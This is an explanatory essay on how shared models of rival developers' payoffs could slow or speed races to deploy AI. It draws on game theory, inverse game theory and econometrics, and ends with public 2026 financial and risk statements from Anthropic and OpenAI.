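# Shared models of rivals' payoffs and their effect on races to deploy AI

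## Races to deploy AI and what a shared payoff model is

A race to deploy AI is a contest in which each developer gains by releasing a system before its rivals do, and in which hurrying leaves less time to make the system safe. For example, two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a system nearly ready. Each can release it now or spend some months testing it and fixing any problems. Alder might be content to wait if Birch waited too, but Alder doesn't know what Birch wants, and a developer that waits alone may permanently lose customers and investors. Birch is in the same position. A shared payoff model is a single model, which both developers can consult, of what each gains and loses by releasing early or waiting. Access to such a model could slow the race or speed it up.

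Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. One obstacle Fudenberg and Koh identify is that a firm may expect its rival to continue at full speed while the firm itself slows down. This belief about what the rival wants and will do may be true or false.

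### Two games that differ in one comparison

Each player can either hold (delay release for safety work) or rush (release early). A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting all its aims and fears as well as money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), one of several works that take developers' professed aims seriously, quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If OpenAI means this, such a race lowers its payoff even when it wins.

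Suppose Alder's payoff is 4 if only Alder rushes, 3 if both hold, 2 if both rush, and 1 if only Birch rushes. Birch's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. Each cell lists Alder's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch holds | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If Birch holds, Alder gets 3 by holding and 4 by rushing. If Birch rushes, Alder gets 1 by holding and 2 by rushing. Rushing is therefore Alder's best response either way, and the same is true for Birch, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces this payoff structure to an experiment in early 1950, before the story about prisoners was added, in which two researchers persuaded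 two colleagues to play the game a hundred times.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. The only one in the first table is "both rush". If both developers hold, either one gains by switching to rush. If one holds while the other rushes, the one holding gains by switching.

Now let the 4 and the 3 change places, so that each developer likes a joint delay even better than a release to itself.

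| Assurance game | Birch holds | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Alder rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Alder does best by holding if Birch holds (4 against 3) and by rushing if Birch rushes (2 against 1). So "both hold" and "both rush" are each a Nash equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each developer in effect tosses a coin, but this matters little for release decisions. Writers on AI also call this game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

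In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a developer's best response to a rival that rushes is to rush too. The games differ only in the best response to a rival that holds, which is to rush in the prisoner's dilemma and to hold in the assurance game.

Only the order of the payoffs matters for finding these equilibria. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use 0 instead of 1 as the lowest payoff in their racing table, and the game is the same prisoner's dilemma. They warn against reading much into the particular figures. The sizes of the payoffs matter when a developer is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose Alder has the assurance payoffs and thinks Birch will hold with probability p. Alder's average payoff is then 1 + 3p from holding and 2 + p from rushing, so Alder should hold only if p is above one half. If Alder's payoff for holding alone were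 −10 instead of 1, p would have to exceed 12/13. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff from rushing is exactly 1 higher than from holding, whatever the value of p.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions two other possible orderings. In Deadlock, both players prefer a joint rush to a joint delay, and in Harmony, each prefers to hold regardless of what the other does. The two developers can also have different orderings. If Alder has the payoffs of the first table and Birch those of the second, Alder rushes whatever Birch does, Birch's best response is to rush too, and the only equilibrium is the bad one.

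### Payoffs, capabilities and intentions

Each entry in these tables is an average over what might happen after release, so it combines how much a developer values each final outcome with how likely the developer's choices make that outcome. This likelihood depends on capability, meaning how fast or how well the developer can build a system. The model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes it easy to separate the values from the likelihoods.

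The model has two players, which are countries, though the same arithmetic applies equally to two firms. Whichever side first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can stand in for people at most cognitive work) receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both hold back or both rush, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either side rushes, both lose c, which represents harm from accidents, misuse or war.

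When both hold, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A side that rushes alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtract the first from the second, and the gain from rushing past a rival that holds is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If rushing is better than holding back against a rival that holds back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worse, the game is an assurance game. Against a rival that is already rushing, both sides bear c whether or not the other side rushes too, so c drops out. Rushing is then better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always above zero, so only the comparison against a rival that holds back can change sign.

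In an invented example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, so the first term is 2. With c at 1, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. A greater fear of disaster, with c at 3, changes the game. Each side then expects 6 if both hold, 5 from rushing alone, 3 if both rush and 1 from holding alone, which is the order of the second table. If c stays at 3 but x falls to one in twenty, perhaps because safety work takes more time, the first term rises to 3.6 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, although both sides value everything as before. A developer that knew its rival's A, B and c exactly could still misread the game by misjudging x.

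Other race models also separate capability from how much a player minds losing, though under other names. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses Δ for the leader's capability advantage, which raises the leader's chance of winning. A player receives 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, so when W is near zero, a developer hardly minds who wins, however far ahead it is. Race theorists often call W enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) likewise treat how adversarial two states are and how capable the laggard is as separate conditions. They find that a laggard that is moderately adversarial or has low capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

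In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit is a function of both firms' capabilities. Two weights in that function set how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit and how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can conceal their internal capabilities for a time, because a firm that stops holding back can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This finding supports openness about capabilities, but it does not address openness about payoffs, since both firms in the model know the profit function from the start.

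A third distinct concept is a developer's intention, which is what it plans to do. Intentions follow from the developer's payoffs and what it expects others to do. Birch may have the payoffs of the assurance game and still intend to rush because it expects Alder to rush. A leaked release schedule is therefore weak evidence of Birch's payoffs, and knowing those payoffs is not enough to predict what Birch will do.

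Alder normally knows its own payoffs but can only assign probabilities to Birch's. Game theorists call a player's private characteristics its type, which here mostly means its payoffs. Birch might be the type that would rush even if its rival waits, or the type that would wait too. If both developers are the waiting type and Alder learns that Birch is, they may still both rush. Birch may think that Alder wants to rush, and so rush to protect itself, and Alder, foreseeing this, had better rush as well. Alder therefore needs Birch to know Alder's payoffs, and needs to know that Birch knows them, and the same is true for Birch. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A document that both developers openly consult comes close to making their payoffs common knowledge, which two private briefings would not do even if their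 contents were identical.

### What the model takes in, computes and gives out

A shared payoff model is a model of every rival's payoffs that all the rivals can consult. Its inputs are estimates of how much each developer values each possible outcome, which may be winning safely, a rival winning safely, sharing the market, or an accident. If the estimates for a developer are uncertain, the model can include several possible types of that developer, each with a probability. It also needs assumptions about capability, such as the x above, to derive the value of an action from the values of outcomes.

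The model uses the developers' payoffs to compute each developer's best response to every action its rivals could take, then the equilibria, and then the likely moves. The last step is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one equilibrium. The assurance game has more than one, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the developers will reach, so the modeler has to add an assumption about what the developers expect of one another.

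A published economic model gives some idea of what a shared payoff model looks like in numbers, although an analyst wrote it for general readers, not as a tool for the labs to consult together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the prize the labs compete for and the hazard they impose on one another, and computes how fast they go when they race and how fast they would go under a common rule. One input, the sensitivity of the contest, is fitted so that racing labs in the model put half their computing power into research. In the model, removing the contest for the prize as the first step closes more than nine tenths of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordination.

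A shared model can provide rivals with at least three kinds of output. It might provide payoffs, such as "Birch prefers a joint delay to releasing alone", and leave Alder to work out the rest. It might provide a forecast, such as a 70 percent chance that Birch releases by March. Or it might provide advice, such as "hold until June", without disclosing anyone's payoffs.

An AI adviser's choice of what to disclose can decide who benefits. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an adviser that knows a hidden fact about a game and can publicly tell both players all, part or none of it. In one example, there are four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. Each side wins half the time on average, whether the adviser discloses everything or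 nothing. If the adviser discloses the situation only when it favours the defender, the defender wins three quarters of the time on average. These figures do not carry over to a race, because the players in the example are pure opponents, while Alder and Birch would both lose from an accident. But in a race too, the same knowledge can produce different results depending on whether it is passed on in full or in part. Mattsson and colleagues also point out that a prediction can change the outcome it is about. For example, a forecast that Birch will release in March may give Alder a reason to release in February.

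A shared payoff model is easy to confuse with shared capability data. From test scores, computing budgets and the state of unreleased systems, Alder can estimate how soon Birch could release, but not whether Birch would want to if Alder held off. A single institution could publish both, but they could still have opposite effects on a race, so a finding about one is not evidence about the other.

A shared payoff model also differs from a binding agreement, because an enforceable agreement changes the payoffs and the model only reports them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to superintelligence is an assurance game. They describe a commitment device as something that alters a player's payoffs until cooperating is best for it even if the other player defects. In the first table above, a fine that subtracts 2 from the payoff for rushing would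 be enough. Rushing alone would then yield 2, compared with 3 for a joint delay, and rushing against a rusher would yield 0, compared with 1 for holding. A shared payoff model would let both developers know that rushing alone yields 4, but it would not change that payoff. An agreement without the right terms may also fail to change the outcome. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an accord that leaves each lab free to choose how much of its computing power goes into research does not slow the race.

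### Two rival claims

People who expect a shared payoff model to reduce conflict start from the assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They think each rushes out of a mistaken fear about what the other wants. If both are openly shown that neither wants to rush past a rival that holds back, they no longer have a reason for that fear. They see much of the race as a misunderstanding, and correct information as the least demanding remedy because nobody has to give up anything or submit to a regulator.

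The opposing claim is that a shared model synchronises the rivals' moves and intensifies the race. Developers that once made different guesses would all act on the same estimate at the same time. If the model forecasts an early release by one of them, the others have a reason to release earlier too, so the forecast may cause the rush it predicts. The model may also show Alder, which had hoped Birch would hold back, that Birch would rush past it. Another version of the claim is that the model speeds up the race by showing rivals how close together they are, but this closeness is in capability, and a model could disclose payoffs without disclosing capability.

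Abraham and colleagues write that if the United States and China come to share the view that being first is worth more than the risks, they are in effect locked into a prisoner's dilemma and both will accelerate. If they instead share the view that the risks are greater, their incentives can favor restraint, provided that they also have ways to establish common knowledge and verify what the other side is doing.

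## What a rival's behaviour reveals about its payoffs

Birch's releases and delays are a natural first source for a shared payoff model because they are harder to fake than its answer if Alder asked what it wants, which Birch may have reasons to shade. Inverse game theory uses what players did to infer the payoffs that would make those actions sensible, whereas game theory normally starts from payoffs and works out what players will do. Many different payoffs usually fit the same actions, and it matters to Alder whether they all imply the same game.

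### Each choice gives an inequality

Each of Birch's payoffs has a two-letter label that gives Birch's action first and Alder's second, with H for hold and R for rush. In the prisoner's dilemma table, for example, RH is 4, Birch's payoff when Birch rushes and Alder holds.

Suppose Birch rushes, certain that Alder will rush as well. If Birch chose sensibly, RR is at least as high as HR. The choice carries no information about HH or RH, because Birch did not think that either outcome was on offer. If Birch instead thought that Alder would hold with probability p, its decision to rush means that

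p·RH + (1 − p)·RR ≥ p·HH + (1 − p)·HR.

Suppose Birch is one unit worse off holding alone than joining the rush, so that RR − HR = 1. The inequality then becomes HH − RH ≤ (1 − p)/p. If Birch rushed when p was 0.8, it prefers a joint delay to rushing alone by at most 0.25. If it held on another occasion, when p was 0.9, the inequality reverses, and the preference is at least 0.11. The two choices together show that Birch is an assurance player with a weak preference for joint delay, between 0.11 and 0.25. The analyst needs to know p to calculate these bounds.

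Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, apply the same idea to games with many players. Equilibrium play yields one linear inequality for each player and each pair of actions, and a standard optimisation method then finds payoffs that satisfy all the inequalities. The same calculation can combine observations from several games. In one example, drivers use the same road network every day, but some roads are closed on certain days. Each closure changes the drivers' options, so each day's traffic can narrow the preferences that could explain their behaviour. But the observer has to know how actions lead to outcomes. Working out both the payoffs and the structure of the game is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

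Behaviour does not uniquely determine payoffs, even for a single decision maker with no rival. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent behaves optimally and try to recover its reward function, their term for its payoffs. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they call degeneracy. In the extreme case, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers note, a payoff of zero for every outcome always satisfies the inequalities used to test whether payoffs fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell deal with degeneracy by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives as clearly as possible. This rule is sensible, but it is the researcher's assumption and can't be inferred from the behaviour.

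Economists call this a problem of identification, because more observations of the same kind would not single out one set of payoffs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reports that even infinite data are not, in general, enough to recover strategic players' complete rewards.

### Why mutual rushing fits both games

If Alder and Birch both rush, each expecting the other to, their choices show only that RR ≥ HR for each of them. This is true in both payoff tables, where RR is 2 and HR is 1. The tables differ only in whether HH or RH is higher, and neither developer has faced that choice.

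| Game | Best response to a rival that rushes | Best response to a rival that holds | Fits mutual rushing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Rush | Rush | Yes |
| Deadlock | Rush | Rush | Yes |
| Assurance game | Rush | Hold | Yes |
| Harmony | Hold | Hold | No |

A long record of mutual rushing rules out only Harmony, which few people would have thought likely anyway. Another hundred such rounds would provide no information about the payoffs in the column for a rival that holds.

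*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same form. The paper looks for all the payoffs that fit the observed play, not just one set of them. In a two-player game with two actions each, one player always picks its first action and the other always picks its second. The second player's payoffs fit if its chosen action does at least as well as its alternative against the action its rival plays. Its payoffs against the rival's other action can be anything.

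In the same example, if the second player sometimes uses its other action, however rarely, the two actions must be equally good for it in an exact equilibrium, because otherwise it would never mix them. A developer that always rushes and one that holds once in a hundred decisions therefore have quite different sets of possible payoffs, but an observer would need about 300 independent decisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the second developer hold at least once. Barbara and colleagues prove that the set of possible payoffs is essentially impossible to learn under exact equilibria unless every action in use has some minimum probability. It becomes learnable if the observer accepts payoffs under which the play is only approximately an equilibrium.

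Birch's behaviour can distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game only when Birch believes that Alder is holding. Alder would have to delay in a way that Birch could check, while Birch had a system it could release. If Birch releases anyway, RH is at least as high as HH, and Birch isn't an assurance player. If Birch waits too, HH is at least as high as RH. The test fails if Birch doesn't notice or believe the delay, because it is still responding to an expected rush, or if Birch waits because its system isn't ready.

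The test is risky for Alder, which gets 1 instead of 2 if Birch rushes past it. A matching delay is also weaker evidence for the assurance game than an early release is against it, because a developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs might hold back for a while to avoid later retaliation from Alder. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of restraint.

A third party could test a rival's payoffs more gently, by offering it payments. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) gives an algorithm by which an outsider can learn the payoffs of players in a repeated game, provided the players learn from experience. The outsider watches them play and can pay them or send them signals depending on what they do. In a race, a government might offer Birch a subsidy for holding while Alder verifiably holds, and raise it until Birch accepts. If Birch has the payoffs of the first table, it switches to holding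 at a subsidy of 1, the difference between its payoffs from RH and HH. An assurance player would hold without a subsidy.

Even that does not distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from Deadlock, because a developer acting alone never chooses between joint delay and joint rush. Birch would face that choice if someone offered both developers a binding agreement to delay.

### Beliefs and the choice of equilibrium

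Birch's choice depends on its payoffs and on p, a belief that the analyst can't observe. Analysts usually assume that firms' beliefs are correct, which lets them infer p from Alder's actual behaviour. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) reports evidence against that assumption. It says biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after regulatory changes, and cites studies of American telecommunications after deregulation and the early years of fast food in Britain and China. The market for frontier AI is also very new. If Birch expected Alder to rush, but the analyst assumes Birch knew Alder was willing to wait, the analyst will attribute to ambition a choice that Birch made out of fear.

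Researchers can sometimes estimate beliefs and payoffs together if something changes one firm's profits directly and affects the other firm only through what it expects its rival to do. Suppose a new rule reduces the profit that Alder loses by delaying, but has no direct effect on Birch. If Birch becomes more willing to hold, that is evidence that it has noticed the change and cares what Alder does. Researchers have taken a similar approach to studying competition between McDonald's and Burger King in Britain, using the number of stores. Such one-sided changes are probably scarce for AI developers, because new chips, laws and research results tend to affect all of them.

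Even when beliefs are correct, behaviour may not reveal a rival's payoffs, because one set of payoffs can have several equilibria. The best-known example in economics is a game in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) describes a game of this kind where different payoffs, combined with different rules for which equilibrium the firms reach, produce the same observed choices.

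For example, suppose two firms, North and South, would each earn between 0 and 1 by entering a market alone, with every value equally likely and the two draws independent. If both enter, each firm's earnings fall by a fixed amount, which may differ between them. The firms know all this, but the economist sees only who enters. Over many markets, both firms enter in 25 percent of cases, only North in 37.5 percent, and only South in 37.5 percent. A fall of 0.5 for each firm fits these figures if a coin toss decides who enters when neither would profit alongside the other. A fall of 0.6 for North and 0.375 for South fits them equally well if North always enters first in those markets.

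*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Tamer, and later Ciliberto and Tamer, with showing how to learn about payoffs in such games even without assuming which equilibrium the firms play. Their approach gives a range of possible payoffs. In the invented market, each firm's loss must lie between 0.375 and 0.6, which is enough to show that the firms hurt each other. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) also treats the rule that selects an equilibrium as unknown.

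In a race, the same gap means that how much an observer should learn from a rush depends on its guess about how developers coordinate. Suppose an observer gives even odds to both developers having prisoner's dilemma payoffs and both having assurance payoffs, and then sees both rush. If it assumes that assurance players always end up in the bad equilibrium, the odds stay even. If it assumes that half of such pairs hold back, the probability of the assurance game falls to one third.

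### Scale, patience and mistakes

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten, or adding ten to each, changes none of its choices. Kuleshov and Schrijvers fix the scale by convention, making the numbers that describe a player's payoffs add up to one. This convention does not affect predictions of what Birch will do. But a mediator would want to know whether Birch cares more about winning than Alder does before asking one of them to give way, and cannot learn this from Birch's choices.

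When players make errors, it is hard to infer the scale of their payoffs from their behaviour. In a common model of noisy choice, a developer picks the better action more reliably as the payoff difference grows relative to the noise. If rushing is worth one unit more than holding and the noise level is 1, the developer rushes about 73 percent of the time. It rushes equally often if the difference is ten units and the noise level is 10. A careful developer with little at stake can therefore behave the same way as an erratic one with a great deal at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) presents a method for estimating both payoffs and the degree of rationality, but the scale of the payoffs must be known in advance to get the exact size of either. If the assumed scale is wrong, the method can still recover how much each consideration matters relative to the others.

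A rival's patience is similarly hard to infer from its behaviour. Birch may rush because it values leadership highly, or because it gives little weight to harm some years away. A firm's discount factor is the weight it gives to next year's profits relative to this year's. In the standard model that Aguirregabiria and colleagues review, any discount factor between 0 and 1 can explain the observed choices equally well unless the analyst adds further restrictions.

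Random mistakes can be dealt with, but systematic ones are harder, for reasons Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns what the agent wants into what it does. An observer sees only the agent's behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. Birch's early release fits a developer that wants to lead and chooses well, but it also fits one that wants to hold and reliably picks whatever defeats its own aims, or one that has no preferences and just releases things.

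Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out silly ones like the last two stories. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a reasonable account of an agent leaves the behaviour the same and makes the description hardly any longer. Some absurd accounts are even shorter than the reasonable one. To infer what the agent wants, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the agent's goals or reasoning that cannot come from observation alone.

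Inference is still useful, because people make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. Nobody needs to take seriously the possibility that Birch is perfectly self-defeating, but the problem has more ordinary versions. Birch's managers might dread an accident but underestimate its probability, or they might understand the risk and not much mind it. Both kinds of managers release early, but only the first would change course after reading a good safety report.

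Errors can even be useful if the analyst knows their form. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. It finds that a follower's payoffs are easier to learn when its choices are noisy in a known pattern. A follower that always chooses perfectly reveals only which option is better for it, whereas one that errs less as the stakes rise also reveals how much better that option is. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) also allows play that is only roughly in equilibrium. It assumes that payoffs depend linearly on a few unknown numbers, such as weights on known considerations. To apply it to an AI developer, an analyst would first have to list the developer's considerations.

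### What auction and entry economists can do

Despite these difficulties, economists regularly infer payoffs from behaviour, and some of their estimates are good enough to be useful.

Online advertising is probably the best case for inferring payoffs from behaviour. Advertisers bid for positions beside search results, and each has a private value for a click. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) estimates these values without assuming an equilibrium or correct beliefs about rivals. It assumes only that bidders learn well enough to have low regret. A bidder's regret is how much better it would have done with the best fixed bid, chosen in hindsight, than with its actual bids.

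Suppose an advertiser's usual bid brought 10 clicks for $30 over some period. A higher bid would have brought 14 clicks for $50, and a lower one 6 clicks for $14. If the advertiser would have gained nothing by bidding higher, a click is worth at most $5 to it, since the four extra clicks would have cost $20. If it would have gained nothing by bidding lower, a click is worth at least $4, since giving up four clicks would have saved $16. If its regret, meaning the most it could have gained by changing its bid, may have been as much as $2 over the period, the range widens to between $3.50 and $5.50.

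Nekipelov and colleagues applied the full version of this method to Microsoft's advertising auctions. They found that typical advertisers bid below their values, commonly by as much as 40 percent. Some listings had almost no regret, but a large share had more, which suggests that the bidders were still learning. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), the same approach yielded a single best-fitting value, though not necessarily the correct one, for all but one of 120 bidders. The remaining bidder's best-fitting values ranged from 49 to 52 on a scale of 1 to 60.

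Prediction is a harder test of methods that infer payoffs from behaviour. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) compared such methods with machine-learning methods that forecast bids directly from past data. The two performed about equally well when conditions stayed the same, but the payoff-based methods did significantly better when conditions changed between the training and test periods. This is the best argument for inferring payoffs, because a shared payoff model is supposed to predict what rivals would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as a joint delay.

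Payoffs are harder to infer from behaviour for AI developers than for bidders in auctions. The auction results depend on many repeated choices, known rules and stable aims, and a race between a handful of developers largely lacks all three.

Search advertisers enter an auction whenever a relevant search takes place, so an analyst sees each of them make many choices under slightly different conditions. Studies of market entry often cover hundreds or thousands of local markets. An AI developer, by contrast, makes perhaps a few major release decisions a year, each about a different system and against rivals in different positions. Pooling data from several developers would give more observations, but the analyst would have to assume that the developers want similar things, which is the point in doubt.

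The auction's rules are also known, so an analyst can use the bids and other data the platform records to work out what a different bid would have won and cost. Nobody can do this for a release date, because people dispute how much a delay improves safety and how much market share it loses. Outsiders may not even know which action a developer chose, since a month without a release might be a deliberate hold or a failed training run. An advertiser also learns from thousands of small losses, while a developer has no past catastrophes to learn from, so low regret is a poor guide to how much a developer fears disaster.

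Nekipelov and colleagues assume that each bidder's private value stays fixed throughout the data. A developer's leaders, investors or view of the risks may change between releases, and its capability, which also shapes its payoffs, changes too. An old release may therefore be good evidence of the developer's payoffs at the time but not of its payoffs now.

The best counterexamples are industries with very few firms. Aguirregabiria and colleagues list studies of computer processors and hard drives, where competition is worldwide and researchers can observe only one market, or very few. Researchers get enough variation by pooling data across firms and many periods. They also rely heavily on other evidence. In much of this literature, economists estimate demand and costs from prices and quantities, take further figures from accounts or engineering estimates, and use the firms' strategic choices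 to estimate only the few numbers that remain. One study of aircraft makers estimated its model without using any strategic choices.

Even a well-estimated model can mispredict how rivals would behave if circumstances changed. One reason is that economists usually set the payoff of one option, such as staying out of a market, to zero, which can distort these predictions. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite a result by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues that, in games which unfold over time, data on choices do not identify the effect of adding a fixed amount to one player's payoffs, although they can do so for a single decision maker. A subsidy for holding is a change of this type. It alters Birch's behaviour, Alder responds, and the size of Alder's response depends on the payoffs that the analyst set to zero.

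The processor and aircraft studies still suggest that an analyst could use different evidence for different parts of a developer's payoffs. The analyst could estimate much of the commercial part from sales, costs and contracts, then check the estimate against the developer's releases. Prices carry much less information about how much weight the developer gives to an accident or a rival's safe victory, so for those the analyst would have to look at what the developer has said, signed and given up.

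## What is publicly known of AI developers' payoffs

Outsiders can learn something about what a developer wants from its accounts, contracts, promises and expensive choices, and in late 2026 they gained much more of this information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a stock-market prospectus in October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI's results reached the press. Both companies had also stated how they might respond to a rival, and both had paused some of their training.

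In the model by Abraham and colleagues, A is the payoff from coming first, B the payoff from coming second, and c the harm that both sides suffer if either rushes. For a real developer, an analyst would also need to know how urgently it needs money, since an urgent need makes waiting worse for it, and whose preferences influence the company's decisions.

### How far to trust the money figures

The most reliable figures are the annual accounts in a prospectus, which US rules require an independent auditor to check. For example, Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic recorded spending $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure for 2025.

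*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports more recent, unaudited figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than those in a typical company announcement.

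OpenAI has no public prospectus, but PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI has filed one confidentially. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. These figures come from press reports about a presentation to investors, and one of those reports relied on an unnamed source.

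Leaked figures can be quite accurate. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* notes that the prospectus confirmed a series of earlier Reuters reports. Before Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at $16.8 billion, within 1 percent of the official figure.

Run-rate revenue, which scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, is less dependable. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI gave a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. As a rough check using the quarterly figures, if revenue grew steadily by 50 percent over the quarter and totaled $10 billion, September's revenue was about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion a year. That is close to the October figure and far below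 the earlier one of about $70 billion.

The gap between Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion probably overstates Anthropic's lead, because the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

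### Coming first and coming second

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from new models doesn't measure the reward for releasing early. If existing customers switch to the newest Claude model whenever it appears, most revenue will come from new models even if a three-month delay would have lost Anthropic no customers. To estimate the value of an early release, an analyst would need to know what Anthropic would have earned from a later one.

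Commercial leads also seem to be short. TechCentral.ie reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and that open models, which anyone can download, trail by about four months on average. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024. But many customers pay extra for quality. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, while Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending.

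A lead could be worth far more if it compounds. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning having AI systems build better ones, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A developer that expects a small lead to grow by itself will value a few months' lead much more than one that expects rivals to catch up soon, even if the two want the same things and disagree only about capability.

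The third quarter of 2026 gives rough evidence of how much a developer loses by being second. Mowshowitz describes it as a period when Anthropic's models did poorly relative to the competition and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 145 percent to 47 percent, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so it survived falling behind for a few months. It is harder to say how much growth it lost by being behind, because Mowshowitz also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, which may also have slowed growth.

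Investors' reactions don't settle the matter. CNA reports that in October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. AI shares were also falling worldwide at the time. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the valuation was back to around $2 trillion by the end of the first morning's trading in November. Now that the shares trade daily, an analyst could use their movements when a rival releases a model to infer investors' estimate of the commercial loss, though Anthropic's leaders could feel a larger or smaller loss.

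Part of that loss is enmity, or how much a developer minds a rival winning safely. Moran reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei said he wanted to improve the AI industry whether or not Anthropic was ahead. If he meant it, Anthropic's enmity is low, but that is easy to say when the company is winning.

### The fear of disaster

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. This estimate is unusually specific for the head of a company, but it is the wrong number for a payoff table, because a decision to hold depends on how much holding would reduce the risk.

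Suppose two executives both put the risk at 20 percent if everyone races, but one thinks a joint delay would cut it to 12 percent and the other thinks 19 percent. The first has eight times as much reason to delay, although both would give an interviewer the same estimate of the risk from racing. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei comes closer to saying how much a delay would reduce the risk. Moran quotes him as believing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce it if developers used the time for alignment research. He doesn't say in that passage how much a delay by Anthropic alone would reduce it.

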